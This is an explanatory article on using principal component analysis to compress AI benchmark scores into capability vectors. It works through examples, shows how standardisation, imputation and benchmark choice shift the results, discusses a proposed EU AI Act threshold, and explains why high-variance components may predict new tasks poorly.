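# Principal component analysis of AI benchmark scores: why it maximises variance, and how well the resulting capability vectors predict new tasks

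## How principal component analysis turns benchmark scores into a capability vector

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that replaces a large set of related measurements with a few weighted sums of them. The statistician Karl Pearson set out the idea in *On lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points* (1901), and Harold Hotelling, also a statistician, developed and popularised it from 1933 onwards. It was used only on small tables until electronic computers made larger calculations practical, and has since spread to fields from palaeontology to atmospheric science. In the 2020s researchers began to apply it to the benchmark scores of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises with a rule for marking the answers. For example, MMLU covers general knowledge, GSM8K mathematics and HumanEval programming.

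The usual reason for doing this is to predict how models will perform on a new task. Suppose a research group has built a test in which a model must carry out a long job on a computer. Each run is expensive, so the group has results for only fifteen models and wants to know how forty others would do. It can look up scores on a dozen public benchmarks for all fifty-five models. These form a score table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The new test, called the target task, has no column in the table.

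Researchers first compress each model's twelve benchmark scores into two or three numbers, its capability vector, and then fit the target against those. This is called principal component regression when the numbers come from PCA. A formula that used all twelve benchmarks directly would have thirteen adjustable numbers (a weight for each benchmark and a constant) and only fifteen results to match. It would match them closely even if they were random, so it would be of little use for predicting the other forty models' results.

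In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 open models from 21 families (sets of models that one developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes). They took the first three principal components as each model's capability vector and used it to predict results on other tasks, including some where the model acts as an agent. Their formula passes a weighted sum of the three numbers through an S-shaped curve, which keeps every predicted score between 0 and 100%.

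### Variance, correlation and standardised scores

PCA relies on a few quantities from elementary statistics, which a small table can show. The five models and their scores here are invented.

| Model | Benchmark 1 (%) | Benchmark 2 (%) | Benchmark 1, standardised | Benchmark 2, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
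| D | 70 | 50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| E | 80 | 45 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The mean score on benchmark 1 is 60. The models' scores differ from it by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 points. The variance, which measures how spread out the scores are, is the average of the squared differences, here 200. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 14.1 points. Benchmark 2 has a mean of 40, a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of 7.1, so its scores are half as spread out.

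Standardising a score means subtracting the benchmark's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Model D's 70% on benchmark 1 becomes (70 − 60)/14.1 = 0.71, so D is 0.71 standard deviations above the average model. Every column then has mean 0 and variance 1, and a benchmark no longer counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.

Covariance measures whether two benchmarks move together. For each model, multiply its distance from the mean on benchmark 1 by its distance from the mean on benchmark 2, then average the products. Model A contributes (−20) × (−5) = 100, and so do B, D and E, while C contributes nothing, so the covariance is 400/5 = 80. It is positive because models that are above average on one benchmark are above average on the other. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, 80/(14.1 × 7.1) = 0.8. A correlation always lies between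 −1 and 1, and the extremes mean that the points fall exactly on a straight line. For standardised scores, covariance and correlation are the same number. (Many programs divide by one less than the number of models when they average. The correlations come out the same.)

Real benchmarks often correlate nearly this strongly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, based on the models' rank order instead of their raw scores, but it varied widely between pairs. Two subtasks that both require recalling attributes from a list, one about penguins in a table and one about coloured objects, correlated at 0.93. A subtask about sport and one about chains of liars and truth-tellers correlated at 0.11.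 Kearns also cites earlier averages of 0.56, from Burnell and colleagues (2023) with 29 models, and 0.73, from Ilić and Gignac (2024) with 591.

A model that is good at one thing tends to be good at many others, and scale is a large part of the reason. Larger models, and models trained with more computation, do better at nearly everything, so a mixed group of models will rank in a similar order on two benchmarks even if the benchmarks have no content in common. Similarly, vocabulary and long jump would correlate in a school with pupils of all ages, because older pupils tend to do better at both. Consistent with this, Ruan and colleagues found that within a model family, the first principal component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

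Kearns tested how much of the correlation between subtask scores could be explained by model size. For each subtask, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts the score from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained. Some of the remaining correlation probably reflects the amount of training text, which can differ greatly between models with the same number of parameters. Some may also come from format, because all the subtasks in Kearns's data are multiple choice and a model that handles multiple choice badly will lose marks on every one.

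### The weighted sum that varies most

When scores rise and fall together, a table with twelve columns holds much less information than twelve unrelated columns would. PCA exploits this by giving each benchmark a weight, multiplying a model's standardised scores by the weights, and adding up the results to get one number per model. Equal weights produce something close to an average score, and weights of opposite sign produce a difference between benchmarks. PCA chooses the weights that make this number vary as much as possible from model to model.

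Put that way, the task has no solution, because doubling all the weights quadruples the variance and one could go on doubling for ever. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, a review of the method, give the usual remedy, which is to require that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Weights of this kind have unit length, and they specify a direction and nothing else. Write w for the list of weights and S for the covariance matrix, a square table with the benchmarks' variances on its diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. The variance of the weighted sum is then wᵀSw, and the first principal component is the solution to this problem:

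maximise wᵀSw, subject to wᵀw = 1.

Lagrange's method, the standard technique for maximising under a constraint, turns the problem into the equation Sw = λw. Multiplying a list of weights by S usually changes its direction, but for certain directions S only stretches or shrinks the list, by a factor λ. These directions are the eigenvectors of S, and the factors are its eigenvalues. Multiplying both sides of the equation by wᵀ turns the left side into the variance of the weighted sum and the right side into λ. Each eigenvalue is therefore the variance along its eigenvector, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

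One number per model is seldom enough, and PCA obtains the others by repetition:

1. Find the direction with the most variance and record each model's score along it.
2. Subtract from every row of the table the part that this direction accounts for.
3. Find the direction with the most variance in what is left, and continue.

The resulting directions are the remaining eigenvectors of S, in decreasing order of eigenvalue, so in practice a computer finds them all at once. A table with twelve benchmarks yields up to twelve components. The analyst keeps the first few, and a model's scores on those are its capability vector.

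The eigenvalues add up to the total variance in the table. When scores are standardised, each benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total equals the number of benchmarks. Dividing a component's eigenvalue by this total gives the component's explained variance, which is the share of the total variance it accounts for.

### Two benchmarks by hand

For the two invented benchmarks, the covariance matrix of the standardised scores has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 in the other two places. With weights w₁ and w₂, the variance of the weighted sum is

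w₁² + w₂² + 2 × 0.8 × w₁w₂.

The two squares add to 1, so the expression reduces to 1 + 1.6w₁w₂. Weights of 1 and 0, which use only benchmark 1, give a variance of 1. Weights of 0.8 and 0.6 give 1.77. The product w₁w₂ is largest when the two weights are equal, which at unit length means 0.707 each. The variance is then 1 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.8. The only direction at right angles to this one has weights 0.707 and −0.707, and its variance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

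Multiplying the matrix S by the list (1, 1) gives (1.8, 1.8), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2). S therefore only scales these two lists, the first by 1.8 and the second by 0.2, and these scaling factors are its eigenvalues. They sum to 2, the number of benchmarks, so the first component holds 1.8/2 = 90% of the variance.

Model D has standardised scores of 0.707 and 1.414. Its score on the first component is 0.707 × 0.707 + 0.707 × 1.414 = 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. Its score on the second is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. D's capability vector is therefore (1.5, −0.5), which means that D is well above average overall and somewhat better at benchmark 2 than at benchmark 1. Model E has the same two standardised scores the other way round, so its vector is (1.5, 0.5). The first component accounts for 90% of the variance, but an analyst who keeps only that component cannot tell D and E apart.

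The same arithmetic works for any number of benchmarks. If every pair among p standardised benchmarks had the same positive correlation r, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + (p − 1)r. With eight benchmarks that all correlated at 0.75, the first component would explain 78% of the variance. Ruan and colleagues found that their first component explained nearly 80%, and the first three about 97%. Figures like these largely summarise how strongly the benchmarks correlate, rather than reveal something new about the structure of machine ability.

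### Pearson's line and Hotelling's schoolchildren

Pearson derived the method geometrically, by finding the straight line that passes closest to a set of points. Here the points are the five models, plotted with one benchmark along each axis. Pearson's closest line is the one that minimises the sum of the squared perpendicular distances from the points, and it lies along the first principal component. By Pythagoras' theorem, for any line through the centre of the points, a point's squared distance from the centre equals its squared distance along the line plus its squared distance from the line. For model D, that is 2.5 = 1.5² + 0.5². The squared distance from the centre is the same for every line, so maximising the spread along the line also minimises the sum of the squared distances from it. For two standardised scores with a correlation of 0.8, Pearson's formula gives an average squared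 perpendicular distance of 0.2, which is again the smaller eigenvalue.

Pearson contrasted the line of closest fit with regression, and the difference matters for anyone who wants to use PCA for prediction. Regression, the usual way to fit a line, picks one variable to predict and minimises the errors in that variable alone. A regression of benchmark 2 on benchmark 1 (both standardised) gives a line with slope 0.8, while a regression of benchmark 1 on benchmark 2 gives a line with slope 1.25 in the same plot. Pearson's example was that the most likely height for a man with a given leg length and the most likely leg length for a man of a given height follow different formulas. The line of closest fit treats the two variables alike and has slope 1 in the benchmark plot. Pearson meant it for cases where both variables are measured with error and there is no reason to treat either as the one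 to predict. In a worked example with ten points, the line of closest fit had a slope of −0.546, between regression slopes of −0.540 and −0.566. The choice hardly matters when the points lie nearly on a line, as they did there, but the slopes differ more when the correlation is weaker.

The example in Hotelling's 1933 paper on principal components is much closer to a table of benchmark scores. Arrow and Lehmann (2005) count the paper among his basic contributions to multivariate statistics in their memoir *Harold Hotelling*. Deakin (2012) reworks the example in *The Vectors of Mind*. In it, 140 American schoolchildren took four tests: reading speed, reading "power", arithmetic speed and arithmetic "power". The two reading tests correlated at 0.70 and the two arithmetic tests at 0.59, but the correlations between reading and arithmetic were weak, from −0.06 to 0.26.

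The four components accounted for 46%, 37%, 13% and 4% of the variance. Scaled to unit length, the first component's weights are about 0.60, 0.51, 0.45 and 0.43. All are positive, and Hotelling interpreted the component as general ability. The second component's weights are positive for reading (0.37 and 0.52) and negative for arithmetic (−0.55 and −0.54), so it contrasts the two subjects. Hotelling interpreted the third component as separating speed from deliberation.

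Deakin doubts that such components have any psychological reality, and quotes the statistician J. Edward Jackson's objection that Hotelling's "general ability" is general only across reading and arithmetic, and that a single extra reading test would have changed all the weights. The same objection applies to AI, because whoever chooses the benchmarks partly decides what the capability vector measures. A table with five programming benchmarks and one history benchmark will produce a "general" component weighted towards programming.

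### Reading the components

Ruan and colleagues' components look rather like Hotelling's. The first, which they label general capability, is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second, which they call reasoning, emphasises mathematics and programming. The third mainly reflects programming. Two mathematical properties of PCA are reasons to be careful with these labels.

The sign of a component is arbitrary. If w solves the maximisation problem, so does −w, because reversing every weight leaves the variance unchanged. Jolliffe and Cadima note that different programs may return opposite signs for the same data. In their example of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, the first component is overall size, and the largest teeth appear at the left-hand end of the plot. Similarly, a strong language model can have a first component of −1.5. One has to look at the weights to know whether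 a high score is a good one. The choice of sign doesn't affect prediction, because the coefficient that links the component to the target task reverses too.

The other property, that PCA forces its components to be uncorrelated, has more consequences. In the invented table, the products of the two component scores are 0.75, −0.75, 0, −0.75 and 0.75, which sum to zero, as they would for any table. PCA therefore cannot show whether general ability and reasoning vary independently across models, because it would return uncorrelated components even if the underlying skills were closely linked.

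The directions are also at right angles to each other, so if the first has only positive weights, every later one must have both positive and negative weights. PCA will therefore produce a "general" component followed by a series of contrasts from any table in which all the scores rise together, whether the rows are language models or schoolchildren. A high score on Ruan and colleagues' second component is best read as strength in mathematics and programming relative to the other benchmarks, so a model that is weak overall can still score high if it does relatively well in those two areas.

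### What "greedy" means

Kearns describes PCA as "greedy" and judges it suboptimal for producing capabilities that carry over to new tasks. In computer science, a greedy procedure takes the option that looks best at each step without revising earlier choices, which often gives a worse overall result. The PCA procedure described above fits this definition because it fixes the first direction before finding the second.

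Suppose that, instead of forming weighted sums, we wanted to pick the two of three benchmarks that best represent all three. Benchmarks X and Y are uncorrelated, and Z correlates with each of them at 0.6. The best single choice is Z, which accounts for 57% of the total variance, against 45% for X or Y. A greedy search therefore takes Z, adds X or Y, and reaches 85%. X and Y together account for 91%, but the greedy search misses this pair because it never drops Z after choosing it.

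PCA does not have this problem. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, took a table of individuals' test scores and looked for the closest approximation with only k underlying dimensions, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared differences across all entries. They proved that this approximation keeps the table's k largest components and drops the rest. The squared error is the amount that the dropped components contributed to the table's sum of squares. PCA applies this result after subtracting each benchmark's mean. So the best three-dimensional summary is the best two-dimensional summary plus one more component, and searching over all sets of three directions at once could not improve on it. The solution is unique unless the last component kept and the first one dropped have equal eigenvalues. For example, if two standardised benchmarks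 are uncorrelated, every direction has a variance of 1, so no single direction is best.

In the invented table, reconstructing model D from its first component alone gives standardised scores of 1.5 × 0.707 = 1.06 on both benchmarks, or 75% and 47.5%. Its true scores were 70% and 50%. Across all five models, the squared errors in standardised units add up to 1, out of a total variation of 10. The reconstruction therefore loses one tenth of the variation, as the eigenvalues indicated, and by the theorem no other one-dimensional summary of this table would lose less.

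Taking the directions one at a time therefore loses nothing. The choice of axes also makes no difference to a linear prediction that uses all k components, because any k axes spanning the same space give identical forecasts. PCA is limited by its objective. Eckart and Young gave equal weight to every entry in the table, and the table has no entries for the target task. The task's results don't appear in wᵀSw, so they cannot influence which directions PCA keeps. Models D and E have the same score on the first component. If the new task depends on something that benchmark 1 tests and benchmark 2 does not, the difference between the two models will be in the 10% of the variance that the analyst discarded.

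## Preparing the scores and deciding how many components to keep

Before running PCA, an analyst has to decide which models and benchmarks to include, how to scale the scores, and how to handle missing scores. These choices change the components, so two researchers can get different capability vectors from the same published scores.

### Standardising and the logit scale

In the invented table of five models, benchmark 1 has four times the variance of benchmark 2. PCA on the standardised scores gave both benchmarks a weight of 0.71. On the raw percentages, the weights are 0.92 and 0.40, so the first component is mostly benchmark 1. The share of variance it explains also rises from 90% to 94%, although the models' performance is unchanged.

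Standardising is the usual choice, and the only sensible one when benchmarks use different units. It works badly for benchmarks where nearly every model scores close to the maximum. Suppose all models score between 96% and 98% on a test, and luck explains most of the differences. Standardising gives that two-point range as much weight as a range from 20% to 80% on another benchmark. Dropping such a test is usually better.

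Even after standardising, a five-point gain on a benchmark counts the same wherever it starts, although moving from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors and moving from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The logit transformation replaces a score p with ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, so differences near the top and bottom of the scale count for more.

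Suppose five models score 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98% on an easy benchmark, and 5, 12, 27, 50 and 73% on a hard one. In logits, each model is about one unit ahead of the previous one on both benchmarks, so the scores correlate almost perfectly and one component explains almost all the variance. In raw percentages, the correlation is only 0.86. The first component explains 93% of the variance, and the second explains the other 7% by separating the middling models from the weakest and the strongest. This second component comes entirely from the percentage scale, but an analyst could easily mistake it for a distinct skill.

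Logits have drawbacks too. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the analyst must first move such scores slightly towards 50%, and the result depends on how far they are moved. Logits also magnify chance differences between scores near 100%. On a test with 100 questions, one more right answer adds 0.04 to the logit of a model at 50% and 0.70 to that of a model at 98%.

### Filling in missing scores

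Few models have a score on every benchmark. To see what the remedies for missing scores do, suppose model E's 45% on benchmark 2 were missing from the invented table. With all five models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

| What the analyst does about model E | Value used | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves E out | none | 92% |
| Fills in the other models' average | 38.75% | 79% |
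| Predicts the score from benchmark 1 with a straight line | 52.5% | 95% |

Filling in the average weakens the correlation, because it makes a model that is strong on benchmark 1 look ordinary on benchmark 2, whereas filling in a predicted score strengthens it, because the new point lies exactly on the line. More elaborate methods also tend to strengthen correlations. PCA imputation, for example, fills the gaps with provisional values, runs PCA, replaces those values with what the leading components imply, and repeats until they stop changing. The filled-in scores then fit the leading components exactly, so a table with many of them looks simpler than it is.

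Leaving out incomplete rows avoids the need to estimate missing scores but can remove most of the table. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance in their scores and the second 7%. Models with complete scores tend to be well known, so they may not represent the rest.

The same paper also computes the correlation between each pair of benchmarks using every model scored on both, with a minimum of five models. This uses more of the data, but the correlations then describe different sets of models and may be inconsistent. If benchmark X correlates at 0.9 with both Y and Z across the same models, Y and Z must correlate at 0.62 or more across those models. Pairwise calculation could still give 0.3 for Y and Z, and PCA on such a matrix produces a component with negative variance, which is impossible.

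### Which models, and how many benchmarks of a kind

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from mixing weak and strong models. In the invented table, keeping only the three strongest models on benchmark 1 (C, D and E) lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 and the first component's share from 90% to 75%. The explained variance from a table full of old and small models may therefore be misleading for someone who wants to predict how the newest models will differ from each other.

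The choice of benchmarks affects the weights more directly. Suppose we have three standardised benchmarks, A, B and C, where A and B correlate at 0.3 and both correlate with C at 0.2. We then add a near-copy of C, such as the same questions in a new format, which correlates with C at 0.95 and with A and B at 0.2.

| Benchmark | Weight in the first component without the copy | Weight with the copy |
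|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Copy of C | not in table | 0.64 |

With symmetric correlations like these, A and B must have equal weights in the first component, and so must C and its copy. The eigenvalue equation Sw = λw then shrinks to two lines, with a for the weight of A and B and c for that of C and the copy:

1.3a + 0.4c = λa, and 0.4a + 1.95c = λc.

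The larger solution is λ = 2.14, with c about 2.1 times a. Requiring the four squared weights to add up to 1 gives the values in the table.

C had the smallest weight of the three before the copy was added. Now C and its copy dominate the component, and the component's correlation with A falls from 0.73 to 0.44, even though the models' abilities haven't changed and the only difference is that one of them is tested twice. The simplest remedy is to average near-copies into one column before running PCA, though the analyst still has to judge what counts as a near-copy.

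The first component can therefore hold a very high share of the variance when the tests are closely related. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applies PCA to 23 cybersecurity tasks and ten models, and the first component holds 95% of the variance. The paper describes a 23 × 10 matrix with standardised columns, which suggests that the columns are the models. If so, the 95% mainly reflects the same tasks being hard for every model, and we can learn little from it about whether models rank similarly from task to task.

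### A proposed test for the EU AI Act

In one case these choices could have had legal consequences. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested measuring these capabilities with the first principal component of a set of benchmarks in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A regulator would pick a reference model, and any model with an equal or higher score would count as having high-impact capabilities.

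Their worked example covers 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They standardised each benchmark's scores and filled in a few missing scores by PCA imputation. The first three components explained 69%, 18% and 6% of the variance. Rescaled to sum to 1, the first component's weights were 0.264, 0.251, 0.251 and 0.233, so the component is close to a plain average of the standardised scores. To score a model, the formula multiplies each benchmark result, written as a fraction, by a fixed number, adds the products and subtracts 5.25. The table shows this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model.

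| Benchmark | Multiplier | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The multipliers differ more than the weights do because each is a weight divided by the benchmark's standard deviation, and GPQA-diamond had the smallest spread. GPT-4o's products add up to 6.23, so its score is 6.23 − 5.25 = 0.98. The study uses GPT-4o's score as the threshold, but calculates it with unrounded multipliers, which give 0.993, and rounds it to 0.99. A company that used the printed formula would therefore find GPT-4o just below the threshold.

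Failed test runs are a more serious problem than rounding, which is easy to fix. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranks 31st of 33 with a score of −2.66. The company built it from DeepSeek-V3, which ranks fifth. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 constantly ran out of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) before submitting an answer. PCA cannot distinguish an unfinished answer from a wrong one. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their analysis a proof of concept with known failures, and warn that the table may contain other cases like this.

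The score table almost certainly contains errors. MMLU-Pro offers ten answers per question, so guessing should score about 10%, but three models have lower scores. QwQ-32B-Preview has 2.7% on MMLU-Pro but 80.5% on HumanEval. Meta's small Llama 2 7B has 8.3% on MMLU-Pro but 73.3% on MATH-level-5, far above GPT-4o. Llama 2 13B has zero on every benchmark except GPQA-diamond. Both Llama 2 models have 39.3% on GPQA-diamond, which is exactly the average of the other 31 models and probably a filled-in value. That score puts them ahead of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger and newer model, which has 35.9%.

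When these three models and DeepSeek-R1 are removed and the analysis is rerun on the published scores, the first component's share of the variance rises from 69% to about 78%. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that their 69% is lower than the nearly 80% in Ruan and colleagues' study. The failed runs may explain much of the gap.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also checked how robust the results were by adding noise to the scores, removing benchmarks and removing models. Each time, they compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, which equals 1 for identical rankings. Removing any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, so about 4% of pairs swapped. Removing two gave 0.80 to 0.88. Even when they computed the component from only three randomly chosen models, tau averaged 0.81.

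These checks measure whether the ranking is stable, not whether it predicts anything. When benchmarks correlate well, almost any average with positive weights will produce a similar ranking. DeepSeek-R1 scored poorly on all four benchmarks, so it will stay near the bottom whichever one the analyst removes, even if that position is wrong. The study has no results from a task outside the table, such as a test of dangerous capabilities, to compare with the scores. The law sets a higher standard than stability. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, benchmarks for this purpose should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk.

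The Commission does not appear to have taken up the proposal. When the Joint Research Centre released it with five companion studies in October 2025, the European Commission (2025) said it expected the findings to inform later policy work. As of 27 July 2026, the law, as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, mentions benchmarks but gives no formula or score. Its only numerical test is still training computation, and a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

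The Commission can supplement the benchmarks through secondary legislation, but it does not seem to be treating this as urgent. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the computation threshold among the year's priorities and systemic-risk criteria among the items set aside. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed even to updating that threshold. The Act's panel of scientific advisers met in Brussels on 23 November to plan its first work, including evaluations. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention the proposal.

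### Variance thresholds and parallel analysis

Hobbhahn and colleagues needed a single score, so they kept one component. A capability vector has no fixed number of components, and the simplest rule is to keep enough to reach a chosen share of the variance. With shares of 69%, 18% and 6%, an 80% threshold keeps two components and a 90% threshold keeps three. The data provide no basis for choosing between these thresholds. Near-copies of a benchmark also distort the count. In the example with A, B and C, two components hold 77% of the variance, so an 80% threshold keeps all three. After the copy of C is added, two components hold 81% and are enough, even though the table has one more benchmark.

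An older rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component has more variance than a single standardised benchmark. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the rule because it tends to keep too many components. The eigenvalues of a standardised table average 1, so even in a table of random numbers some exceed 1 by chance.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, measures how large those chance eigenvalues are. *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026) describes a common version. The analyst generates 500 tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one, standardises them and computes their eigenvalues. The analyst keeps the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds the largest eigenvalue in 95% of the random tables, keeps the second if its eigenvalue exceeds the second largest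 in 95% of them, and so on, stopping at the first component that fails.

How many components can be distinguished from noise depends heavily on the number of models. With 55 models and 12 benchmarks, as in the research group's table, random numbers typically give a largest eigenvalue of about 2, or 17% of the total variance. With Kearns's 4,395 models and 19 subtasks, the figure is about 1.1, or 6%. Small components are therefore much easier to tell from noise in the larger table, and Kearns kept five. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied parallel analysis to 156 models and ten benchmarks, along with factor analysis, a related method that treats measurement error separately. It kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kearns's result, because the two studies used different benchmarks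 and different numbers of models.

Parallel analysis can also be too strict about the components after a dominant first one. In the Joint Research Centre example, the four eigenvalues must add up to 4 and the first is about 2.76, which leaves 1.24 for the other three. Random tables of that size typically have a second eigenvalue of about 1.1. To pass, a second component would need nearly all the remaining variance, so it would fail even if it reflected a genuine skill.

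### Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a borderline component. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, started from the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. It kept benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, using the best result for models tested at several reasoning settings. It then applied a logit transformation to scores between 0 and 1 and filled the gaps by nearest-neighbour imputation, which estimates a missing score from the five most similar models and gives closer ones more weight.

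The first component held about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is again a kind of general average. In the parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest were consistent with noise. The second component had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work, such as OSWorld (0.35) and The Agent Company (0.42). It had negative weights on two visual tests and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26), a set of advanced mathematics problems. The post calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

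Its author takes this as modest evidence that AI abilities are partly separate. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component is more believable than its borderline size alone would suggest, because noise would be unlikely to divide the two companies' models so neatly.

But the way the table was prepared may have contributed. If few models have taken the agent tests, the nearest neighbours of a Claude model with a missing score are likely to be other Claude models, and copying their scores would make the family look more uniform. Versions of one model also resemble each other much more than independent random rows do. Five similar Claude models can pull a component towards themselves much as a near-copy of a benchmark does, and ordinary parallel analysis doesn't correct for this.

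Other researchers have found one factor or three. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that rates tasks by the abilities they require, attributes the disagreement to changing populations of models and to sets of benchmarks that are too narrow. It gives Epoch AI's reliance on reasoning and mathematics tests as an example. On this view, the number of factors may change with the next group of models or benchmarks.

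### Choosing by error on withheld data

For prediction, the best number of components is the one that gives the smallest error on results withheld from the fit. The research group with fifteen results on its new test could set one model aside, fit the formula to the other fourteen and predict the missing result, then repeat this for every model. It would do this with one, two and three components and compare the average errors. With so few results, the differences may be mostly luck, so it makes sense to add a component only if it clearly reduces the error. The lowest average error will also slightly understate the error to expect on new models, because the group chose that number of components for its low error.

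Before any target results exist, an analyst can choose the number of components by hiding some scores in the table and checking how many components predict them best. The analyst should hide single cells instead of whole rows. Projecting a model whose whole row is hidden onto the components uses the same scores that the reconstruction is tested against, so the error falls with each extra component, even one that is noise.

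These rules can disagree. In the table with A, B, C and the copy of C, the second eigenvalue is 1.11, which is about what random numbers produce with 33 models, so parallel analysis would keep only the first component. But the first component accounts for only 20% of the variance in A, and the second accounts for another 45%. If the target task resembles A, a vector without the second component will predict it poorly, and a check against withheld target results could reveal this.

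## Why the directions of greatest variance need not predict a new task

A component can account for most of the variance in a score table and still predict a new task poorly, while a component the analyst dropped would have predicted it well. The arithmetic of principal component regression explains how this happens and when it is likely.

### What each component contributes

Principal component regression predicts the target from the components the analyst kept, with coefficients that minimise the squared errors on the models with known results. The algebra is short because the components are uncorrelated, and Massy (1965) set it out in *Principal Components Regression in Exploratory Statistical Research*.

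In an ordinary regression on benchmark scores, each coefficient depends on which other benchmarks are in the formula, because the benchmarks overlap. Uncorrelated predictors do not overlap, so each coefficient is the same as if its component were the only predictor. It equals the covariance of the target with the component, divided by the component's variance. Write cⱼ for the covariance of the target with component j. The component's variance is its eigenvalue λⱼ, so the coefficient is cⱼ/λⱼ. Multiplying the component by this coefficient gives a prediction whose variance is (cⱼ/λⱼ)² × λⱼ, or cⱼ²/λⱼ. Dividing by the target's variance gives the component's contribution:

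share of the target's variance explained by component j = cⱼ² / (λⱼ × variance of the target).

This is also the squared correlation between the component and the target. The contributions add up, and together they equal the share that a regression on all the original benchmarks would explain. (This is exact when the components are uncorrelated across the models used in the fit. Among fifteen models taken from a table of fifty-five, it is an approximation.)

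The eigenvalue is in the denominator, so a large one does nothing for the prediction unless the target also varies with the component. A second version of the formula seems to point the other way. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores plus an error unrelated to them. Write β for the target's weights and wⱼ for the component's. The covariance is then λⱼ(βᵀwⱼ), and the contribution becomes

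λⱼ(βᵀwⱼ)² / variance of the target.

In *Rejoinder*, Cook (2007) uses this version for the first component. The eigenvalue is now in the numerator because, when the target's weight on a component is fixed, their covariance grows with the component's variance. The term βᵀwⱼ measures how closely the target's weights align with the component's, and it can be zero even for the component with the largest eigenvalue.

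### A target that the first component misses

In the invented table of five models, the two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 and the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. If each component is divided by its standard deviation, a target equal to 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The target's covariance with the unscaled first component is 0.6 × √1.8 = 0.805, so that component contributes 0.805²/1.8 = 0.36 of the target's variance. For the unscaled second component, the covariance is 0.8 × √0.2 = 0.358 and the contribution is 0.358²/0.2 = 0.64. The first component therefore holds 90% of the variance in the scores but explains only 36% of the variance in the target, and an analyst who keeps only that component loses the other 64%.

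| Model | First component | Target result | Prediction from the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −1.57 | −0.67 |
| B | −1.5 | 0.22 | −0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | −0.22 | 0.67 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.57 | 0.67 |

The prediction puts D well ahead of B, but B does better on the target.

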